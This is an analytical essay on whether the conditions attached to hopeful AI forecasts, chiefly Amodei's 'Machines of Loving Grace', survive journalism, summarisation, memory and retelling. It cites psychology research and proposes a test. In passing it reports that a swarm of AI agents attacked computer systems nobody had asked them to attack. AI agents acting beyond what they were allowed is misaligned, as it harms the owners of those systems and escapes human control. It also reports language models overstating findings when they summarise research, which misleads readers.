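A change from "could" to "will" is weak evidence about motives or effects. An editor may have written a headline that the reporter disliked, and a reader may have understood "will" as journalistic shorthand.

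Joshi systematically counted what evidence people cited, but not whether they wrote "could" or "will". To measure how often "could" becomes "will", researchers would have to choose a set of original claims before knowing what happened to them, then find every repetition and have several people judge independently whether it kept the condition. They would also have to count the claims that became more cautious, as Lloyd's did.

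## What happened to the conditions in "Machines of Loving Grace"?

Another way to study slippage is to see how other people describe a text whose author stated conditions. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei imagines how AI might improve the world over a few years. He usually writes about the risks, which he calls the only thing standing between people and a fundamentally positive future. The title comes from a Richard Brautigan poem in which benevolent computers free people to enjoy nature, as Sherwood News explained in *Another AI manifesto just dropped*.

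Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He assumes that powerful AI will arrive reasonably soon and asks what could happen in the five to ten years afterwards.

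### A century of progress in a decade

The forecasts for medicine rest on an estimate of how biology advances. Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that biology is short of insight as well as data, and that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Ten years would then bring a century of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and often have to be done in sequence.

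Amodei expects this compressed century to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, and thinks it could double the human lifespan to 150. He also thinks cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, he says, and a century at that pace would cut them by 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A 95% fall would take nearly 150 years, so AI would have to improve on the trend as well as compress a century of it.

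He applies the same reasoning to the brain and expects cures for most mental illness. His other forecasts are less confident.

| Area | What could happen within 5–10 years of powerful AI | What that part of the essay says it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 50–100 years of medical progress | Time for experiments and clinical trials |
| Mental health | Cures for most mental illness | Much the same as biology |
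| Poverty | About half the health benefits reach even the poorest countries; economies there grow by 20% a year in a "dream scenario" | A huge effort by charities, governments and AI companies, despite corruption and distrust |
| Governance | Democracies lead the world and freedom spreads | A coalition of democracies gets ahead in AI, keeps advanced chips from its rivals and shares the benefits with countries that join |
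| Work | People find meaning in relationships and projects, even if AI does every job better | In the long run, a new kind of economy that nobody has yet designed |

The dream scenario for poverty is also demanding. Amodei puts income per person in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 and hopes it could reach China's present level, roughly $13,000, in five to ten years. At 20% annual growth, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so getting close to China's level would take the full decade. Population growth would further slow the rise in income per person. The East Asian economies he cites as a precedent grew about 10% a year.

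### Where the conditions stand

Amodei writes in his second paragraph that he is describing a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right". He repeats the phrase near the end, some 14,000 words later, and adds that such a world would take "a huge amount of effort and struggle".

"Everything" covers many conditions without specifying any of them. Alignment, probably the most important, comes up only in passing, in a list of things that limit what intelligence can achieve. Amodei says there that an aligned AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people, and adds in brackets that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks".

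The later sections state their conditions much more explicitly. Amodei calls the dream scenario for poverty "not what happens by default" and says people must work together to make it more likely. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy, and says democracy's triumph is "perhaps not even likely". The section on governance also begins by supposing that health and poverty have gone well, and the section on work begins by supposing that governance has gone well too.

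Amodei attaches the most conditions to the forecasts he trusts least. His medical forecasts have limits, such as the length of a clinical trial, but these mainly affect how fast progress comes and don't address what to do about dangerous AI. A journalist could therefore quote the whole list of cures accurately without including any conditions about that danger, because the list doesn't contain them.

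### Ten descriptions of the essay

Web searches for the essay's title and Amodei's name turn up news reports, trade reviews, a podcast and forum posts. In ten of these, three writers stated a condition when they presented the essay, three only hedged or mentioned danger, and four did neither. These counts cover only the passages that present the essay, so some writers may have mentioned a condition elsewhere.

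Quartz's report kept the condition most exactly, quoting both "if everything goes right" and Amodei's sentence about effort and struggle. An October 2024 Axios newsletter called the vision his "best-case scenario" and noted his "raft of scholarly caveats". The Atlantic also kept the condition, in a profile that AI the News That's Fit to Prompt's *Dario Amodei's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026) chose as its lead story in March 2026. According to the profile, Amodei "does not say that this utopian AI future is inevitable", and it depends on companies developing AI in the right way.

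Some articles only hedged. The Verge's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI will lead to a utopia* (2024) quoted Amodei's admission that his predictions were bound to be guesses. Sherwood News found "plenty of hedging" and some possible obstacles in the essay. EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, an enthusiastic review for lawyers who handle electronic evidence, repeated his remark that many implications of powerful AI are dangerous.

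The post *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), on the forum MetaFilter, dropped the conditions most clearly. It said Amodei had detailed how the five to ten years after powerful AI "will play out". Krohn (2024), in *The Anthropic CEO's Techno-Utopia*, introduced the essay as a "techno-optimistic vision" and an exciting read. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gave only the title and the subtitle, "How AI Could Transform the World for the Better", which says "could" but states no conditions.

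The fourth was eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic CEO Channels His Inner Altman to Envision AI's Promise* (2024), which took its summary from The Verge and repeated a mistake in it. The Verge had listed uploading your mind to the cloud among the things Amodei envisions, but he had written that uploading would probably not be possible within the period. The ten descriptions are therefore not all independent readings of the essay.

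Quartz quoted Amodei's condition, but in the next paragraph it reported him as writing that the world "will be much better" thanks to AI. He had said this only of the world in which everything goes right. Quartz and The Verge also joked that the good future depended on fundraising. Quartz opened by saying that Anthropic's AI was ready to solve the world's problems if the company could raise billions of dollars, and The Verge put much the same thing in its headline. Readers of either report would remember that condition instead of Amodei's.

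Ten items from a web search can't show how often writers in general dropped the condition. The count is also slightly lenient because it treats "best-case scenario" as a condition, though the phrase implies that things could go worse without saying what would make the difference. By a stricter standard, two of the ten items include a condition.

### Was the opening caveat enough?

On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one reader suspected that Amodei had chosen what to include by asking what would make ordinary people feel positive about AI. Another replied that Amodei says in the first two paragraphs that he worries about the risks and is describing what happens if everything goes right, which seemed coherent to them. The critic answered that the public could follow the essay far more easily than anything Anthropic had published about extinction, and that the word "extinction"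 appeared nowhere on the company's website or Amodei's own. A third commenter pointed out that Amodei had discussed existential risk in written testimony to the US Senate.

They were partly judging different things. The caveat is clear to anyone who reads this one essay from the beginning. The critic was asking what the public would learn from everything Anthropic publishes, and no caveat could make up for the lack of an equally readable essay about the danger. Amodei published such an essay fifteen months later.

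An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion thought the essay honestly reflected Amodei's beliefs. The employee saw a 30–40% chance of much stranger technology arriving within the same few years. Among the remaining futures, the employee placed the essay's outcome at the 80th percentile, so about four in five would be worse. This is one person's guess, but it gives a rough idea of how much "everything goes right" assumes.

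Several readers also noticed that Amodei's forecasts depend on AI staying only somewhat smarter than the best people for a decade, which he hadn't presented as a condition. They thought AI would soon design far more capable AI unless somebody slowed it down, and one doubted that most people would realise the forecasts might depend on a massive effort to do so. In a footnote, Amodei had said that he expected AI to help build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine because of other limits, such as the speed of experiments.

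### The conditions move to the front

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei describes the earlier essay as a dream of a civilisation where "the risks had been addressed". This states the condition better than "everything goes right", because he goes on to name the risks. AI systems might turn against people or help terrorists cause mass destruction. A dictator or company might use them to seize power. They might also put huge numbers of people out of work, or change the world so fast that it becomes unstable. He says the odds of overcoming these risks are good "if we act decisively and carefully".

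By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought that investing in safety was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since the summer, and AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He had mentioned this possibility only in a footnote in 2024. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

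In the same essay, he summarizes his 2024 forecasts, saying he believes AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". In the 2024 version, the five to ten years began only when powerful AI arrived. He may think it has nearly arrived, but a reader who sees only the new sentence can't tell that the forecast ever had a starting condition. His general condition, "carefully wielded", comes three sentences later, so even the author separates the cures from the condition when he has only a paragraph.

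In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which he announces that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to have more time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft.

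Critics doubt that this condition is strict enough. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would probably have to agree to slow down too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei keeps opening with AI's great potential and asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Both objections concern how hard the problem is, which Amodei's list of good choices can't settle.

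### How journalists covered the warning

Reports on Amodei's warning essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", conveyed more of its optimism than reports on "Machines of Loving Grace" had conveyed of that essay's warnings. Axios reported in January 2026 that Amodei "insists he's optimistic" that people will get through the transition. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay in the headline "more for his remedies than his warnings". Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* reports that a Twitter summary presenting Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes had three million views.

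Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's view that powerful AI may pose "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. Amodei had attributed those words to an imagined official's report, after asking readers to suppose that a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appeared in about 2027. Fortune included the word "may" and mentioned the geniuses, but didn't say that the scenario was a thought experiment.

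These are only a few articles, but the structure of Amodei's two essays may explain the difference. The warning essay discusses what to do about each risk, so a journalist can hardly summarise it without mentioning something that needs to be done. The training delay was even easier to report because it was news in itself. The headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, mentions both the delay and the guardrails, but no cures.

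### Does the head of an AI company gain either way?

The Verge called the 2024 essay "a pitch for investors". Anthropic was reportedly hoping to raise money at a $40 billion valuation, and Altman had published a similar vision shortly before OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. Amodei had anticipated this objection. He wrote that AI companies that talk about the benefits "can come off like propagandists", and gave this as one reason he usually talked about risks.

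An investor who remembers the cures described in "Machines of Loving Grace" but forgets the conditions is at least as likely to invest in Anthropic as one who remembers both. Amodei can therefore write an honest essay and still profit when other people quote it without the conditions, and he has little financial reason to correct them.

EDRM's reviewer rejected the idea that the essay was only a sales pitch, and agreed with Amodei that people need hope as well as fear. Amodei also has a personal motive. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he told CMSWire that he gets "really angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down. All of this suggests that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that his forecasts are right or rule out a financial interest.

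People also accuse Amodei of self-interest when he writes about danger. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha describes the familiar charge that Amodei is frightening the public to protect Anthropic's market position, but doesn't believe it. Both hopeful and alarming essays could help the company, since hope attracts investors and fear may bring the favourable rules that Sacks accused it of seeking. But if a critic would see self-interest in whatever Amodei wrote, readers can't use the charge to decide which of his claims to doubt.

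Amodei's actions that set Anthropic back are better evidence. He says leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a real sacrifice. A reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many of its researchers to safety work. The company got favourable headlines in return, and it can make up some of the lost time later. Amodei has also written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders will find it easier to hold him to that now that he has let independent evaluators work inside the company.

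## Do readers remember the conditions?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving people a hopeful account of AI's future, conditions included, and asking them weeks later what that future depended on. The nearest studies use other texts or measure other things. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts each read one of four randomly assigned passages, but three were warnings (one by Bill Joy) and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. In the survey behind UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Menon and Zhang told some people that AI could take jobs soon, which hardly changed what they believed. A single survey couldn't show what they would remember.

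The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from subjects such as health news, car advertising and an antibacterial chemical. It is fairly good evidence that conditions are lost before a text reaches the reader, and again when the reader tells somebody else. It is weaker evidence that readers themselves forget the conditions.

### On the way to the reader

Most people learn about research from the news, and journalists take much of that coverage from press releases. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. They graded causal claims by strength, ranking "might increase cancer risk" below "can increase", and "can increase" below "increases". Moving up this scale is much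 like changing "could" to "will".

A third of the press releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When the release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. Journalists therefore added some of the exaggeration, but it usually appeared first in the university's press release, which the scientists normally approve. The comparison can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news, since press officers and journalists might both be inclined to exaggerate an exciting paper.

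Exaggerating didn't clearly help press officers get attention, though that might be why they did it. Releases with exaggerated causal claims got into the news 57% of the time, compared with 50% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020), Bratton, Adams and colleagues found that such claims became less common after the 2014 study.

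Caveats in press releases can also carry over into the news. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found that the odds of a caveat in the news were more than nine times as high when the press release contained one. Because that study was also observational, the same group of researchers then ran a trial, *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). They randomly chose which of 312 press releases would receive suggested changes before nine press offices sent them out. Some suggestions made the main claim more cautious, and others added a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect.

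In the random comparison, about 15% of news stories included such a sentence when the researchers had suggested one and 10% when they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was small partly because press officers had started adding caveats without being asked and rejected some of the suggestions. When the researchers instead compared releases by their final content, 20% of news stories included the sentence if the release did, and under 1% if it didn't.

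The 20% is encouraging for press officers, who can get a caveat into the news by writing one. But it also means that four out of five stories left the caveat out even when the journalist had it. This is probably the closest thing to a measured rate of how often conditions get dropped. The rate may be somewhat different for hopeful writing about AI, because a journalist might find a precondition, which concerns what somebody has to do, more newsworthy than a caveat about the strength of the evidence in a wine study.

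Poynter reports that researchers used a computer model to compare hundreds of thousands of news articles and papers, and found that journalists often understate how certain scientists are. For example, they may replace a precise number with "roughly". A journalist who understates certainty can still leave out a condition.

### Do caveats bore people?

A writer might cut the "if" for fear that it makes a story dull. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, using short science stories with or without a caveat at the end. People rated how confident the researchers seemed, or how interesting the story was, on a scale from 0 to 100.

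A general caveat, which said only that more research was needed, lowered perceived confidence by about 14 points, and a specific one that also explained why lowered it by 19. These effects were 0.90 and 1.18 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Interest changed by less than half a point. Journalism students in a mock newsroom were also no less likely to choose press releases with caveats than those without.

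The researchers then tried caveats that had no bearing on the conclusion. One story about testosterone and empathy ended by warning that testosterone also activated a particular part of the brain. People still thought the scientists sounded less confident, by about six points. Readers can evidently respond to the words "one caveat" without learning anything from the caveat, and readers of a hopeful essay could do the same.

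These conditions made the caveat very easy to remember, because the stories were a few paragraphs long, the caveat came last, and the questions followed immediately. Bott and colleagues say that nobody knows how well people remember caveats over time, and that people tend to remember the gist and forget the wording. They also suspect that a caveat in a subordinate clause, such as "whilst this was a very small study", may have less effect than one in its own sentence. If that is true, the subordinate clause "if everything goes right" is a weak way to state the most important assumption in a 14,000-word essay.

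### When an AI model writes the summary

Many people now read an AI-generated summary instead of the original. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models and checked whether they made broader claims than the original texts. One of the original papers reported that a weekly dose of a diabetes drug worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving particular treatments. A Llama model's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for young people with type 2 diabetes, and left out the dose, the time limit and the other treatments.

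Six of the ten models broadened claims more often than chance would explain. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did so most often, in 26% to 73% of cases depending on the model and the instructions. The odds of containing a broad claim were almost five times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries that experts had written for doctors. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

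Peters and Chin-Yee applied a strict standard, counting a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as broadening a claim, though many readers would hardly notice it. They also tested no model newer than March 2025, so their percentages are weak evidence about the models people use now.

Two studies from 2026 used newer models or asked a related question, but neither repeated the comparison. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that AI models rated sweeping scientific claims more highly than laypeople did, so models might be less likely to notice when a claim needs limits. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examined assistants that store a user's preference for short answers and then leave out information the user needs. In one part of the study, GPT-6 Luna played an ordinary reader who had to make a plan from the assistant's reply. Its plans were harmful or uninformed 20% of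 the time in the baseline condition and 23% under the kind of stored preference that affected it most. This was the only clear difference among six comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

That result is only partly reassuring. The researchers explain that their stand-in reader could fill the gaps from its own knowledge, but a person who reads a three-line summary of "Machines of Loving Grace" may never have heard of alignment and so be unable to supply the missing condition.

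### Does picturing a future make it seem likelier?

Even if readers take in the condition, simply imagining the hopeful outcome may make it seem more probable to them.

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), by the psychologist John Carroll, reports an experiment run before the 1976 American presidential election. Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win than the other group did, though imagining a victory is no evidence that it will happen.

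Derek Koehler reviewed such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and argued that people who explain or imagine an outcome temporarily treat it as true, then interpret other evidence in that light and fail to look for alternatives. If he was right, stipulating a good outcome is riskier than it looks, because a reader who assumes for an hour that AI has gone well may not fully stop assuming it afterwards. The effect should be strongest for people who write such scenarios, because they have to explain how the good future came about, though at least one of them, Michael Vassar, kept his doubts.

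Detail can add to the problem. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the coming year. The first group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations at 0.14% on average. The second group put the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations at 0.47%, though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion made the break in relations easier to believe because it supplied a cause. People make this mistake much less often when asked to count cases, such as how many people out of 100 fit each description.

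Stating a condition can backfire when it is presented as an event that happens. "AI cures cancer" is at least as likely as "researchers solve alignment in 2031, and AI then cures cancer", but the longer version may sound more plausible because it explains how the cure became possible. A worldbuilding timeline contains dozens of such steps. If a story needs 40 events, and each has a 95% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has a probability of 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. A reader who finds every step reasonable may think the story is much more likely than that. Writing "if researchers solve alignment" is safer because it makes clear that they might fail.

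Recent experiments with longer texts give mixed support to the idea that imagining something makes it seem more likely. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI system to write a personal scene about a distant risk. The risk felt closer to them than to people who read an expert's description, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations in two experiments, though a risk can feel close without seeming probable. Participants' attitudes changed less reliably.

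*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a climate experiment, found something like the opposite. Its letters contrasted a future in which society acts on climate change with one in which it doesn't. Readers felt better about the good future and worse about the bad one than people who had read neither letter. But they thought the good future was less likely, by 0.42 points after a letter from a future person and 0.30 after one from a future child. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. The letters are still closer to conditional optimism than Carroll's election is, because they made the good future depend on what people do. Perhaps readers took the condition seriously and doubted that society would meet it.

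### Does the reason for doubt fade first?

In the 1940s and 1950s, psychologists noticed that a message from an untrustworthy source could become more persuasive over time, which they called the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people remember the argument but forget their reason for doubting it, or stop connecting the two. If conditions work the same way, readers would remember the predicted cures but forget the conditions attached to them.

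*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 sets of results, most of them from American university students. On average, people given a reason to doubt the message agreed with it slightly more at a later test, by 0.08 standard deviations, but the views of people who had read no message changed by the same amount. People given a reason to trust the message agreed with it less over time, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The gap between the doubting and trusting groups therefore narrowed on average, but the message didn't become more persuasive.

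The effect was stronger when the reason for doubt came after the arguments and readers were motivated and able to think about them. In those cases, agreement rose by 0.25. This is awkward for hopeful essays, because people who choose to read a long essay about AI are likely to be motivated. They may absorb the case for a cure more thoroughly than a casual reader, and so remember more of it when the doubt fades. The result also gives writers a reason not to save the conditions until the end.

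Imagining what a message describes may make the problem worse. Kumkale and Albarracín describe an experiment by Mazursky and Schul (1988) in which a disclaimer followed and undermined an advertisement for a new car. People told to imagine themselves driving the car and to think about the arguments became more persuaded over time, by 0.59 standard deviations. People without these instructions became less persuaded, if anything. The 0.59 estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost zero to more than one standard deviation. The experiment is still relevant because readers of a hopeful scenario are asked to do something very similar.

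The comparison with conditions is still loose. In 71% of the data sets, the reason for doubt was that the source lacked credibility, whereas a condition changes what the message claims without affecting the source's credibility. The closest match in this large literature is a 1963 study by Papageorgis, who put reservations inside the text. Agreement changed by −0.09 for his message about finding oil and by 0.24 for his message about life expectancy in cities, but both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

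Research on memory also suggests that readers will remember the picture longer than the condition. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann's *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2022) compared how long stories and statistics influence beliefs. According to a summary of the 2024 version, the influence of statistics fades much faster because people find stories easier to recall. The condition "provided that alignment succeeds" has no characters or events, unlike the story of a cured patient. But writers can also convey a condition through a story, such as that of the paperclip maximiser.

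It may also matter whether readers learn the condition before they form the picture. Bott and colleagues review experiments on corrections, which often use a report of a fire. People read that gas cylinders in a closet caused it, then learn that the closet was empty, and many still blame the gas. *The continued influence effect and situation models* explains how the same thing might happen with information about a source. Readers who learn early that a source is unreliable can build this into their understanding of the event, but those who learn it late may store it separately and lose the connection. Labels added to finished stories seem to have this weakness, since *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that warnings on fake news helped only briefly.

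An essay that opens with its condition may therefore have an advantage over one that adds it at the end. But in a long essay, the opening paragraph is far from the passages about cures, and none of these experiments used a text nearly that long; Kumkale and Albarracín's messages averaged 510 words.

### Passing it on

People also tell each other about what they have read. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied this in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, using 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, and discussed them with a second person, who talked to a third, and so on.

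In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, the second repeated 13 of them, and only three reached the end, all distorted. After the heavy losses at the start, each piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at every step. Even at that lower rate, a condition would survive five retellings only about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33. The researchers found no sign that some kinds of information were lost more easily than others, so conditions may be no more likely to disappear than anything else. But a conditional claim about AI stays intact only if both its promise and its condition survive, and people can easily pass on one without the other.

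Statements about triclosan's harms lasted longer in the chains than statements about its benefits, which doesn't fit the idea that people naturally turn a cautious hope into a confident one. If talk about AI works in the same way, "AI could cure cancer if we learn to control it" might end up as "we can't control AI", with no mention of the possible cure. Similarly, Drexler's grey goo became famous without his precautions.

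People also changed the message to fit their own views. Those who thought triclosan was risky tended to drop the reassuring parts, and those who were less worried tended to drop the warnings. In computer simulations based on the experiment, even a balanced message gradually came to match what the group already believed. The triclosan result may therefore not apply to people who share hopeful essays because they already like them, since they may drop the dangers first.

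These conversations were face to face, and nobody could check the original. Online, a person can share a link to the original with every condition intact, though many people who see the link will read only the title. A long chain of conversations is therefore a better model of how people talk about an essay than of how the essay itself spreads.

A smaller experiment tested memory and retelling separately. *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling* (2012) describes how people recalled and retold exact quantities they had heard in conversation, some of which the speaker had hedged. People were less likely to mention the hedged details when retelling the conversation, even though hedging helped them remember. A reader who never mentions the "if" hasn't necessarily forgotten it, and may just think the story is better without it. The study was about hedged numbers in speech, so it is only suggestive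 here, but it means that researchers shouldn't judge memory by what people repeat.

### An experiment that would settle it

A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether readers remember the conditions. Researchers could write three versions of a 1,500-word account of a good future with AI that depends on a definite condition, such as somebody learning to oversee systems smarter than people before companies build them. The first version would state the condition at the start, the second would repeat it wherever the story depended on it, and the third would replace it with neutral sentences of the same length. To imitate reading by choice, people would pick a topic from a short menu, and a computer would then assign the version at random.

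Half the readers would answer questions immediately and again a month later. The other half would answer only after a month, because asking them about the condition earlier would remind them of it. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes a similar schedule, with tests after about 10 and 30 days and a reminder for some participants.

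The first question should be open, such as "What would have to happen for this future to come about?" The researchers should then ask how likely the good future is overall, how likely the condition is to hold, and how likely the good future would be if it does and if it doesn't. People who don't know which version each reader saw would score the open answers.

These questions would separate forgetting from a change of mind. In the earlier example, the chance of a good outcome was 0.58 overall and 0.9 if the condition held. Readers whose estimates drift from about 0.58 towards 0.9 have probably forgotten the condition if they can no longer name it. If they can name it but now think it is more likely to hold, they have changed their minds. The version without a condition would show how many people would have thought of one for themselves.

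Researchers could also ask each reader to describe the text in a three-sentence message to a friend. If readers who can name the condition leave it out of the message, the condition is being lost in retelling rather than forgotten.

The study would have to be large, because different wordings of a message usually have similar effects (*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*). Researchers need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions. Three versions and two schedules make six groups, or 2,400 people. If 30% failed to return after a month, the researchers would have to start with about 3,400. Bott and colleagues paid people £1.30 for nine minutes. At that rate, half an hour from each person would cost about £15,000 in total, which is a small fraction of XPRIZE's prize money for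 hopeful films.

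## Do hopeful pictures make people work on the conditions or relax?

A reader can remember what a good future depends on and still leave the work to others. Relaxing in this way can make that future less likely, which is a different problem from misjudging the odds because one has forgotten a condition.

In the earlier illustration, a good outcome had a 0.9 chance if the condition held and a 0.1 chance if it failed. If p is the chance that the condition holds, then

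P(good) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

With p at 0.6, the chance of a good outcome was 0.58. If a hopeful picture attracts money, votes and researchers, and so raises p to 0.7, the chance rises to 0.66. If it leads people to think somebody else is handling the problem, and p falls to 0.5, the chance drops to 0.50. A writer who thinks these two effects equally likely should expect, on average, no change in the chance of a good outcome. This applies only to conditions that people can affect.

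Suppose a million readers, each doing an equal amount, could together raise p from 0.6 to 0.7 and so raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.08. Each reader would add only 0.00000008. Someone who understood the essay perfectly might decide that this isn't worth an evening a week, but if all million readers decide the same, they lose the whole 0.08.

### Daydreams and blood pressure

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has studied for decades what happens when people daydream about success. In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) examined fantasies of an ideal future reached by a smooth path. Such a fantasy can be realistic, but the person enjoying it hardly thinks about obstacles, setbacks or effort. "Good Singularity", from Foresight's 2023 workshop, is much like these fantasies. Kappes and Oettingen suspected that people who enjoy imagining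 a success relax as if they had already achieved it.

In the first experiment, 164 female students imagined wearing a beautiful pair of high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined how much everybody admired them, and the other half questioned whether the shoes were so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which rises when people prepare for effort, fell by 1.7 points in the first group and rose by 0.2 in the second. The difference is small, given that individual readings moved by as much as 29 points.

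In the second experiment, 50 students thought they were about to compete for a $200 essay prize. Those who imagined winning it felt less energetic than those who imagined things going badly, at 2.18 against 2.75 on a five-point scale. In the third, students either imagined everything going really well in the coming week or just wrote down their thoughts about it. The first group felt less energetic straight away, and a week later they reported getting less out of the week, at 5.74 against 6.57 on a seven-point scale.

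In a fourth experiment, Kappes and Oettingen left some students thirsty. Fantasies lowered energy more when people imagined satisfying a pressing need, such as thirst. If this also applies to hopes for the world, the readers who most want a good future could relax the most.

In the third experiment, 95% of the students who wrote freely about their week mentioned a doubt, a problem or an obstacle, compared with 44% of those asked to describe an ideal week. This is particularly relevant to worldbuilding contests because people seem to include conditions on their own unless they are asked to leave them out.

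These experiments are a weak basis for conclusions about AI. The samples were small and consisted of American students, nine of the 49 participants in the third experiment didn't return, and several results were only just statistically significant. The daydreams were also about personal goals, which the dreamer has to work toward, whereas most people who read about a future with AI couldn't align a model however energetic they felt. A loss of energy would matter much more among the researchers, officials and company heads who can influence how AI develops.

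### Adding the obstacle

In a passage quoted by the British Psychological Society, Kappes and Oettingen wrote that they expected fantasies that "depict obstacles, problems and setbacks" to be better at producing energy. In Oettingen's method for this, called mental contrasting, a person imagines the wish coming true and then thinks about what in their present life stands in the way. A student who wants a good grade might picture the grade, then the phone that keeps interrupting her revision.

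In *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals*, Oettingen, Janetzke and colleagues (2005) found that mental contrasting leads people to commit themselves if they expect to succeed and hold back if they don't. Oettingen, Mayer and Sevincer (2009) similarly found that it energized people who had high expectations of success, in a study where participants had to give a talk in front of a camera.

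Giving up on a hopeless private goal frees a person to pursue a better one. It is more of a problem with AI, because nobody can swap humanity's future for an easier goal. A reader who pictures a world without disease, then learns that it depends on solving alignment, may lose interest in the whole subject if they think alignment is hopeless. A writer who presents a hopeful picture and names its condition therefore also has to give readers some reason to think that people can meet the condition.

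Readers may remember a condition better if it comes before the hopeful picture, but in mental contrasting the obstacle comes after the wish. A writer could do both by opening with the condition and returning to it after each promised benefit.

### Hope about the climate

Researchers have tested hopeful messages most thoroughly on climate change, where people also have to act together, but they still disagree about the results. Troy et al. (2025), in *Can you picture it*, describe a debate between scholars who warn that frightening messages leave people feeling helpless and others who think people need to feel threatened to avoid a false sense of security.

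*A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) starts with the news that global carbon emissions stopped growing in 2014 for the first time in 40 years. According to its abstract, reprinted on the blog Desdemona Despair, 431 people in the main experiment read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk and less distressed than those who read the pessimistic one, and were less motivated to reduce emissions. They also didn't feel more able to make a difference, which was how hope was expected to help.

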